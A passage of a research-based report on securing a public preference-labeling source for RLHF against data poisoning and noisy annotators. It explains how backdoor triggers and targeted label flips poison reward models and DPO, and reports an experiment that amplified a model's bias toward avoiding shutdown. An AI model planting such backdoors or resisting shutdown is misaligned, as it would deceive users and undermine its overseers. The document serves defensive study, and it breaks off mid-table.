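Attackers also differ in their aims. One might want a general shift, such as friendlier answers about a political party. Another might want a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

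### How many false labels the mathematics requires

Suppose 100 honest people compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A, so the reward model learns to score A higher by 1. An attacker who wants B to score higher by 1 must reduce A's share of the labels to 27%. An attacker who can change existing labels has to flip 46 of them, while one who can only add labels needs about 170 new ones. If 1,000 honest people split the same way, both numbers are ten times as large.

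Flipping labels requires fewer changes than adding them because each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. The two labels' pulls on the scores always add up to 1 (0.27 and 0.73 at a gap of 1), so each flip changes the total pull by exactly 1. An added label for B pulls less as the model's predicted probability of B rises, and its pull is only 0.27 when the attacker reaches the target.

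Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, extend this reasoning to a whole dataset. Their attacker knows everything about the training process and adds comparisons to a fixed collection until the trained model behaves in a chosen way on every prompt. For a reward model that scores single answers, they prove that the cheapest attack needs no more than

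added comparisons = (2n‖ω‖ + λ‖ω‖²) / 0.28

Here n is the number of existing comparisons, ‖ω‖ is the size of the reward weights that would produce the attacker's chosen behavior, and λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. The 0.28 is the most one added comparison can contribute. If ‖ω‖ is 1, λ is small, and each of the example source's 500,000 labels counts as one comparison, the formula gives about 3.6 million.

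The 3.6 million figure is an upper bound on how many false comparisons an attacker needs, and far fewer might also be enough. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. The formula subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so for a large dataset the bound can be negative and rule nothing out. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the earlier result as showing that an attacker must add data in proportion to the original dataset, but the proofs don't establish that.

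Yang and colleagues prove a minimum number of labels that an attacker must flip. They work out the total pull of the honest labels on a model that already behaves as the attacker wants, then divide it by the largest change that one flip can cause. In the example with 100 people, that is 46 divided by 1, so the attacker must flip at least 46 labels. If the honest labels consistently oppose the attacker's aim, the minimum rises with the size of the dataset. They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the minimum amount of flipping needed to attack reward models.

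The operators of a public source could calculate and publish such floors for the changes they fear most. The floors would hold only for the simple models in the proofs, in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features. Training a real language model also changes the features themselves, and nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for that case.

### Annotators who exaggerate to get their way

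Some people might give false labels because they want more influence over the model, not because they want to do harm. If a majority vote decided each comparison separately, they would have no reason to lie, since voting for the answer they dislike could only hurt them. But in training, a label on one prompt also affects how the model answers others, which can give them a reason to lie. Someone who cares only about how a model discusses guns might give fifty false labels on other subjects to push the model toward a style that suits their side.

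Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make an existing method for combining diverse preferences perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the annotator strongly disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

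Completely removing the incentive to lie would do more harm than good. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a training method that never rewards lying can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can leave nearly everyone unhappy. For the example source, with 10,000 annotators, the guarantee would be at most one ten-thousandth of the best result. This worst-case limit doesn't predict what would happen with real annotators, but it rules out a perfect technical fix.

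They propose a partial fix based on the median. Suppose five annotators think the right level of caution is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median are both 4. If the most cautious person claims to want 20, the average rises to 6.8 but the median stays at 4. The proposed method fits a separate reward model to each annotator and takes the median of each feature's weight. But this suits a small group of people who each give many labels. Fifty labels are far too few to fit a reward model to one person, and the error bound grows with the number of annotators, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a panel of 10,000.

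### What happened in experiments

Experiments on language models began with attacks that needed little data. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, describe RankPoison, a 2024 study in which a malicious annotator reversed some labels to favor longer answers. The trained model wrote noticeably longer answers and otherwise seemed to behave about as well as before. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested an attack that adds whole comparisons in which the winning answer mentions a chosen subject in a chosen tone.

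In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of models. They trained 22 open models with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels, after altering 3% of the comparisons. In each altered comparison, they added a trigger phrase to the prompt and rewrote the winning answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. When prompts contained the trigger, mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, most models mentioned these subjects about as often as clean models did.

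Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear trend, meaning that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises in a straight line with the share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their own equations suggest otherwise. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted line (read with natural logarithms) gives these rates:

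| Poisoned share | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

On this curve, a small poisoned share has almost no effect, but the effect rises steeply as the share grows. The curve covers only one trigger, and results vary widely between triggers. When Fu and colleagues kept the share at 3% and tried other trigger phrases on the same model, the rise in Tesla mentions ranged from 5 to 97 points. A public source therefore can't pick a poisoned share and declare anything below it safe.

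The effect of false labels also depends on the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels on some comparisons that contained a trigger in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. With DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons made a small Qwen3 model give harmful answers to 93% of harmful requests that included the trigger, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. When they instead trained a reward model on poisoned labels and then used ordinary RLHF, even 5% had almost no effect, probably because reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model writes, and a model that has learned to refuse seldom writes a harmful one.

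This protection depended on the earlier stages of training. Before RLHF, developers usually train a model to imitate good example answers. Sanderson and colleagues found that if an attacker had also poisoned a small part of those examples, a poisoned reward model could bring out the harmful behavior in the larger models. Clean preference labels reduced the hidden behavior to nearly zero. So a trustworthy public source could suppress problems that began elsewhere. But testing only the source's labels could miss a danger that appears only when they are combined with other data.

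*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a less successful attack on DPO. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack worked on 30% of tests with one model and 7% with another, even though the models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned comparisons. DPO can widen the gap in probability between two answers while both remain unlikely, so a model can learn to prefer an answer and still rarely produce it.

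The most useful experiment for a public source is in *SAFER*, by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026). They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons and flipped the same number of labels either at random or in the comparisons their analysis ranked as most important for safety. The table gives the smaller model's scores on a standard safety test, where it scored 92.3 when trained with no labels flipped.

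| Labels flipped | Chosen at random | Chosen for their effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 |

About 500 well-chosen flips did far more damage than 5,000 random ones. The chosen flips left the model's score for ordinary chat roughly unchanged, so a general quality check would have missed them. Flipping 5% at random lowered that score from 89 to 84. A larger model showed the same pattern on safety.

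### Why theory and experiments seem to disagree

How much false data an attacker needs depends mainly on how much of the model's behavior the attacker wants to control. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to control all of it, so the false data has to overcome honest data on every subject, which may take millions of added comparisons. In another paper, a backdoor attacker needs only 2% of the data, because the aim is to change the model's responses only to prompts that contain a rare phrase. Honest annotators have never seen that phrase, so the attacker's 2% may be all of the evidence about it.

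The formula from Nika and colleagues fits this explanation. If no honest data is relevant to the target, n is zero and only the term λ‖ω‖² / 0.28 remains, which can be small however large the rest of the dataset is. The formula applies only loosely here, because honest data on ordinary prompts still affects how a real model responds to the trigger.

The attackers also have different access. In the backdoor experiments, they could put the trigger into prompts, which an ordinary annotator can't do. Shi and colleagues selected labels after training a reward model on the whole dataset. The theorists also give their attacker complete knowledge, but they require a precise result in a simple model, while experimenters count an attack as successful if the model misbehaves often enough.

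### Thirty infiltrators among ten thousand

Suppose an attacker controls 30 of the example source's 10,000 annotators. These 30 give 1,500 labels, or 0.3% of the total. If they could choose their own comparisons, they could put three people on each of 500 comparisons and outvote the two honest annotators. The attacker would then decide the majority on 0.5% of the comparisons. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, flipping a chosen 0.5% of comparisons cut the safety score by 9 points.

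This plan fails if the source assigns comparisons at random. The chance that three or more of the 30 are assigned to any given comparison is less than 1 in 3 million, so they would probably not control even one of the 100,000. On the 500 comparisons the attacker cares about most, they would give 7 or 8 of the 2,500 labels. Lying about everything they saw would have much the same effect as random flips, which barely changed the safety score.

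Infiltrators can still recognize a topic and give false labels only on that topic. Random assignment limits the damage by keeping their share of the labels on every topic close to their share of the panel. If 20,000 comparisons are political, the 30 infiltrators will give about 300 of the 100,000 political labels, which is again 0.3%. If annotators could skip comparisons freely, infiltrators could raise their share by skipping hundreds of prompts to reach the ones they wanted. The source should therefore record skips, limit them and replace each skipped comparison with another random one.

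The public source should also keep the people who write prompts separate from the people who judge the answers. To plant a backdoor by reversing labels, as Sanderson and colleagues did, an attacker has to put the trigger phrase into prompts and then get the wrong answer chosen. If randomly assigned strangers judge the answers, most of them will choose honestly.

With these rules in place, the attacker's main option is to control more of the panel. On an opt-in panel, an attacker might do this by registering several hundred fake accounts. A panel that recruits by mail from random addresses is harder to infiltrate, because attackers can't invite themselves and would have to find existing members and pay them. Random recruitment therefore makes the source more secure as well as more representative, provided the source keeps its members' names secret. None of the experiments above tested this,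 so the argument is based on arithmetic and on how such panels recruit.

Random assignment does not protect against an insider who can edit the database. The insider could pick the 500 most useful comparisons and change the majority on all of them by altering at most 1,500 labels. The source would need records that reveal any later change.

### What overlap protects and what it erases

Even a much larger attack would give infiltrators a majority on few comparisons. If they make up 5% of the panel, or 500 people, they will hold at least three of the five places on about 0.12% of comparisons, or roughly 116 in all. More often, one or two infiltrators will change the result when the honest votes are close. The figures in the table apply if infiltrators always vote for the answer that fewer honest people prefer.

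| How honest people split | Wrong majority, no infiltrators | Wrong majority, 5% infiltrators |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 32% | 37% |
| 80 to 20 | 6% | 9% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.9% | 2.4% |

On a contested comparison, the random choice of five people causes far more wrong majorities than the infiltrators do. But infiltrators favor the same kind of answer each time, so a reward model can learn their preference.

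The obvious defense is to keep only the majority's verdict on each comparison, so that a single false label seldom counts. This takes some influence away from an attacker, but it also takes influence away from people with minority preferences, which is a serious drawback for a public source. Suppose 20% of the public prefers B to A on many similar comparisons. A majority of five labelers would choose B only about 6% of the time, and a reward model trained on those verdicts would learn a gap of 2.8 in A's favor, when the true gap is 1.4.

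Training on all five labels keeps the minority's views in the data and is still fairly safe. Infiltrators who make up 5% of the panel would lower A's share of the labels from 60% to 57%. They could change which answer gets the most labels overall only if the honest public were split more evenly than about 53 to 47. The source should therefore publish every label separately and leave any majority voting to developers. Majority voting does much less harm on questions of fact.

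### Filters, robust training and inspection

The source could also try to find and remove infiltrators. Gold questions won't catch them, because they pay attention and will answer correctly when the answer doesn't matter to the attacker. Checking for disagreement with other annotators works poorly on contested topics, because an infiltrator who votes against the majority on all ten political comparisons looks just like an honest person with firm minority views. A better clue is a group of accounts that agree with one another suspiciously often, though members of the same political party may also do so.

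Developers can instead use training methods that tolerate some false labels. One of these, rDPO, corrects for label noise. Fu and colleagues tested it against an attack that flipped labels to make a model's answers worse when a trigger was present. The attack lowered the quality score by 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and by 28.6 with rDPO. IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, reduced the drop to 22.7 points, so most of the damage remained. *TPO* (2026) tests newer robust methods with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Those shares are realistic for a very noisy dataset but far above the fraction of 1% that a careful attacker might use.

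Another option is to inspect the reward model itself. Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between winning and losing answers, then used a language model to pick out the ones that concern safety. They kept 32 features and used them to score each comparison by how strongly it favors safe behavior.

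Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing the same number at random changed each score by no more than a point. However, Shi and colleagues removed comparisons from the original dataset, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method can find false labels planted by an attacker. In principle, a flipped label on a clear-cut safety comparison should stand out because its score would go from very high to very low, but the source would need a clean reward model to calculate that score.

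The method also requires someone to decide in advance which features are good. That is reasonable for instructions on building a weapon, but on political questions, a filter that deletes comparisons where people chose the "wrong" answer would skew the data as an attacker would. A public source could use the scores to choose which comparisons a new random group of annotators should judge again, but it should never delete labels because of the score alone. Shi and colleagues warn that the analysis can also help attackers, since the same ranking shows which labels would do the most damage if flipped.

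### Honest labels on rigged answers

Some attacks need no false labels. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) starts from the fact that a label records which answer someone preferred but not why. If a model's good answers also tend to promote a brand, honest people will keep choosing them for their quality, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that promote the brand.

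To demonstrate this, they trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, it tended to write either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Before RLHF, 19% of the answers mentioned AI, and afterward nearly all did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so the increase didn't come from a preference for the word itself.

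The same trick worked on people. In a survey, they chose an answer that mentioned AI over one that didn't in 36% of the comparisons, and chose the one that didn't in only 1.3%. In the remaining comparisons, both answers mentioned AI or neither did. Hahm and colleagues got similar results for nine other biases, including sexism, promoting Nike and a desire to avoid being shut down. When they made the two kinds of answer equally good, the bias stopped growing.

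A small amount of such data can be enough to increase the bias. Hahm and colleagues mixed comparisons of this kind into HH-RLHF, then used the resulting reward models to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model. The bias didn't grow when these comparisons made up 3% of the data, but at 5% it grew about as much as with the fully rigged dataset. The effect was much weaker in models without the link between the bias and quality that Hahm and colleagues deliberately built in their main experiments. Full RLHF with a reward model trained on the rigged comparisons raised mentions of AI from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another. Whether the link arises in ordinary training is still an open question.

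The defenses they tried worked poorly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited mentions of AI to 59% and 67%, but the answers then improved much less. A detector that looks for two distinct clusters of answers had a false positive rate of 56%. Even reward models trained without the rigged data made the bias worse, because they also favored the better answers. A developer whose model has this problem therefore couldn't fix it by switching to a reward model trained on clean public labels.

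For a public source, this is the main danger in letting developers submit their own answers. A developer could promote its products even if the panel were honest and perfectly representative. A good sample of answers needs to draw on several companies' models anyway, and doing so should help here because some of the good answers would then lack the promotion.

The source can also test for the problem with matched pairs of answers that differ mainly in the suspected feature. Hahm and colleagues' rigged reward model gave the higher score to the answer that mentioned AI in 77% of such pairs, even though the judge whose rankings it was trained on tended to prefer the other answer. If annotators and the reward model disagree in this way, the model has learned something that people didn't mean to teach it. The test works only for features that somebody thinks to check, so the source should let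 outsiders propose matched pairs, including the developers' competitors, who have a strong reason to look for hidden advertising.

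## Experiments on question design and annotator quality

Even without an attack, honest annotators can give a public source misleading labels. Their labels depend partly on how the source lays out the question, and some people click an answer only because the form requires one.

### One task in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a labeling task that differed only in layout. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and asked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

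| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

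The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as survey research predicts. Eckman and colleagues explain that people given a list of boxes to tick often stop after one or two reasonable choices, whereas separate yes-or-no questions make them consider every option. Kern and colleagues suspect the one-screen layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In the two layouts that split the work into batches, annotators used each label less often when it came in the second batch, possibly because of fatigue.

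The layout also affected the trained models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each version. For offensive language, the model from the one-screen layout agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Accuracy on test labels pooled from all five versions varied much less, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and 68% to 70% for hate speech. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

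Nobody has repeated this experiment with preference labels. If these labels are similarly sensitive, a public source that redesigned its form between years could mistake the effect of the new layout for a change in public opinion. It could avoid this by giving the old form to a random half of the panel for one more round.

### When there is no opinion to record

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers collect many such "non-attitudes" and train on them as if they were values. It sorts responses into four types. The examples are from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. Each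 example shows the scores one person gave an identical answer on different occasions.

| Type | What happened | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to give a score | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person built a judgment from whatever stood out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
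| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person had a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a test for each kind of instability. If people change their answer when they see the same item again later, they may have had no attitude. If they change it when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, they probably constructed their answer on the spot. If swapping the order of two answers changes the choice, they may be taking shortcuts. A fourth test compares a person's answers across different items that involve the same value. None of these tests can detect people who consistently understand a word such as "better"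 differently from others. Detecting them requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups use the word.

They applied the repeat test to PRISM and found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from the criteria.

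The rewording test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings for these two requests were 80 and 65. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have had a reason to find one wording worse. Even so, a source that used only one wording would have missed the 15-point difference in average ratings.

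Both datasets use scores, but choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring one. There is little evidence on how consistently people choose, and it is not reassuring. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons of answers to their own past questions. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the mismatches may have been switches to "about the same", which was also an option.

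### Does filtering remove noise or people?

PluriHarms (Ghafouri et al.), the source of the 18.6% of flipped harm verdicts mentioned earlier, also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points. Its appendix suggests a smaller shift. The 13 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

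To count flipped verdicts, they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150, but filtering out the less consistent half accounts for only 17 of those changes. Dropping a random half would probably have changed a few verdicts too, but they don't report that comparison.

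Their measure of consistency also has a problem. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they compared how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much a random set of that person's ratings varied. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from benign to harmful. By this measure, an annotator who gives 90 to everything about self-harm looks more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for instructions, even though the second annotator may have read more carefully.

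Besides removing noise, this filter makes the dataset stricter, because the less consistent half of annotators were more lenient. Demographic traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a source could miss this shift if it only compared its panel's age, sex and education before and after filtering. Li and colleagues also found that some disagreement about harm is systematic. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings and people with more education gave lower ones, though all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation.

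Inconsistent answers to identical questions are a fairer reason to act against an annotator than variation within a topic, because someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 is adding noise whatever their politics. A source can also give inconsistent people less weight instead of removing them. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of preferences about robots' behavior, had every participant repeat 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and weighted people by their consistency. Weighting is gentler than exclusion, but it skews the results in the same direction if inconsistent people hold different views.

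Another option is to correct the totals. Suppose repeats show that a group answers at random 20% of the time, and 60% of its labels favor answer A. Random clicks contribute 10 of those 60 points, so A's share among the considered answers is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 62.5%. This keeps everyone in the sample and stops a group from looking more moderate than it is just because its members were tired.

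### Training and gold questions

Quality control usually starts before the first label, with a tutorial and often a short quiz. Training catches people who have misunderstood the task, but its effect is limited because, as Eckman and colleagues report, people tend to skip instructions and rarely click on definitions. Those who do read the examples may copy them too closely. When a question has no correct answer, an example of a "good" choice teaches annotators the designers' taste. A public source should therefore train people to use the form, and either let them interpret "better" themselves or state the intended meaning in the question itself.

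Gold questions check whether annotators are paying attention as they work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. As candidates, they chose the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

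They then tested two kinds of check on 90 paid annotators: gold questions chosen in this way, and explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". People who passed the gold questions did better on the remaining tasks than those who failed, and this gap was wider than for the explicit instructions. An inattentive person can spot an instruction and obey it without reading anything else.

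But a reward model can also be confident about a matter of opinion, which would make an unfair gold question. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the candidates. A stricter rule would be to use only pairs in which one answer is broken, such as one that repeats the prompt or replies to a different question. Pairs of identical answers also work if the form has a "no preference" button. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes such pairs to check that annotators notice the answers are the same.

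### Agreement and the Dawid-Skene model

The most common agreement statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement among annotators with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On matters of taste, where disagreement doesn't suggest error, alpha can be misleading. Suppose the public splits 73 to 27 on every comparison and everyone answers sincerely. Two people then disagree 39% of the time, compared with 50% for two people clicking at random, so alpha is 1 − 0.39 / 0.50, or about 0.21. Most researchers would call that poor. If everyone ignored the content and clicked the longer answer, alpha would be a perfect 1.

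Annotators who disagree with each other can still give stable ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, annotators compared pairs of AI answers on five-point scales. Different people's ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.45. But when the same people saw some pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a more sophisticated model that treats the correct answers and each annotator's error rates as unknown and estimates them together. A simplified version gives each annotator a single accuracy. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 34, Ann is outvoted on 18, and Ben and Cal are each outvoted on 24.

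1. Start by assuming that the majority is always right. Ann's accuracy is then 82%, and Ben's and Cal's are 76% each.
2. Use those accuracies to work out how likely each answer is to be correct. When Ann stands alone, the odds in her favor are (0.82 / 0.18) × (0.24 / 0.76)², which gives her a 31% chance of being right.
3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy from these probabilities, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing.

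The estimates settle at 90% for Ann and 60% for each of the others. When Ben and Cal outvote Ann, the odds that she is right are now (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the model picks her answer. For a factual question, this can be much better than counting votes.

The model goes wrong when a question has no single correct answer. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer blunt answers and 30% always prefer gentle ones. The model would label the blunt answers correct and estimate the minority's accuracy at close to zero. Because it treats anyone below 50% accuracy as reliably wrong, it would even count the minority's votes for gentle answers as evidence for blunt ones. A public source should use the model only for questions of fact.

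### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labeling avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare it with the usual practice of having an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. They assume that an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin:

chance of matching the expert = 1/2 + ηc/2

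chance of matching one's own earlier label = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are and how far the expert shares the public's views, and δ is how often even a careful person wavers. If the public and the expert each favor A with a probability of 73%, c is only 0.21, and a perfectly careful annotator matches the expert 61% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that in three real datasets with many close calls, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per person to distinguish careful annotators from careless ones, but each annotator at the example source gives only 50 labels.

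If δ is 0.2, a careful person repeats the same choice 90% of the time, so repeats are far more informative. But real people may be less consistent. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a δ of 0.64 if all ten participants were careful. Repeats would then separate a careful person from a random clicker by 18 percentage points, compared with 11 for the expert. That is still an advantage, but a handful of repeats would not be enough to judge anyone. With three repeats per person, removing everyone with at least two mismatches would remove half of the random clickers and 24% of the careful annotators.

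Repeating questions also fails to catch annotators who follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer or, for an infiltrator, favoring one party as instructed, because their answers are consistent. Reversing the order of the answers does at least expose people who always click on the left.

### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction is meant to make honesty profitable when nobody can check the answers. Paying people when they agree with someone else doesn't achieve this, because a person who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A would earn more by choosing A.

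Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that uses a third answer. Suppose you compare goldfish poems A and B, a second person compares C with B, and a third person compares C with A. Each label counts as 1 if the person prefers the first poem named and −1 otherwise:

your payment = (your label × second person's label) − (your label × third person's label)

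If you prefer A to B, that is a hint that A is good and B is bad, so other people will probably prefer C to B (a label of 1) and A to C (a label of −1). In that case, your honest answer earns you 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who clicks at random, or always picks the first poem, earns nothing on average, so the scheme catches laziness without a gold question.

The proof assumes that all annotators see noisy versions of one shared order of quality and that nobody knows in advance which answer is more popular. Both assumptions may not hold on contested topics. Suppose the public scores A 1 point above B, with C halfway between, and an annotator who prefers B knows this. On average, that annotator would lose 0.49 by honestly choosing B and gain 0.49 by choosing A. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings of several answers, but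 its proof also requires each honest comparison to be more likely to match another person's than to contradict it. People who know they are in the minority don't meet that condition.

There is little evidence that such payments work on real people, and some evidence that they backfire. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers without an incentive to be truthful were more honest, but telling the truth took no effort in this game, whereas annotators may have to read two long answers to compare them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that occasional checks by a trusted evaluator provide stronger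 incentives than many peer prediction schemes while using fewer checks. Gold questions can check whether annotators are attentive, but not whether they report their true preferences, because no evaluator can verify those.

### Pay, fatigue and the "no preference" button

Pay can therefore reward attention but should never depend on which answer someone chose. Liu, Wang and colleagues show mathematically that, as the number of checks grows, pay that rises smoothly with measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing bonus. A fixed cutoff gives people a reason to do only enough to pass. But the example source can run so few checks that bonuses would depend largely on luck. A fixed rate for the expected time is fairer and gives nobody a reason to rush. Kern and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage above the US federal minimum, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour.

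Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Eckman and colleagues also cite a study in which annotators flagged fewer tweets as they went on. The annotators may have tired, or the earlier tweets may have made the later ones seem mild. Showing comparisons in a different random order to each person spreads either effect evenly across the comparisons, but doesn't prevent it.

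A "no preference" button lets people without an opinion say so, but survey researchers have long worried that it also lets lazy people avoid choosing. In one labeling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% chose "don't know", and offering that option didn't change the overall distribution of labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people called the two answers "about the same" in 18% of judgments. The results may differ because finding two answers equally good is different from being unable to judge them, so a source should offer both options.

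Without those buttons, indifferent annotators click at random. If 18% of people are indifferent and the rest split 73 to 27, forced choices would split 69 to 31. A reward model would then learn a gap of 0.8 between the answers instead of 1.

### Suggestions from AI

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether showing annotators an AI model's suggested labels saves time. The study had 410 annotators identify themes in quotes from community conversations. They took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions, and they accepted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly.

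When Schroeder and colleagues graded the AI models using labels from annotators who had seen suggestions, the models' measured performance rose. A developer could therefore improve its score by supplying the suggestions. The usual basic test questions wouldn't reveal the problem, since annotators failed them about as often with suggestions as without. A public source should not show annotators suggested labels. Annotators who secretly ask a chatbot for the answer are a separate problem.

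### A protocol for the example source

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats to estimate one person's consistency. That would add at least 30% to the work of someone who gives 50 labels. The example source would do better to use repeats to measure the consistency of the whole panel, and gold questions to find inattentive individuals.

| Task | Number per person | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
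| New comparisons | 50 | The 500,000 labels |
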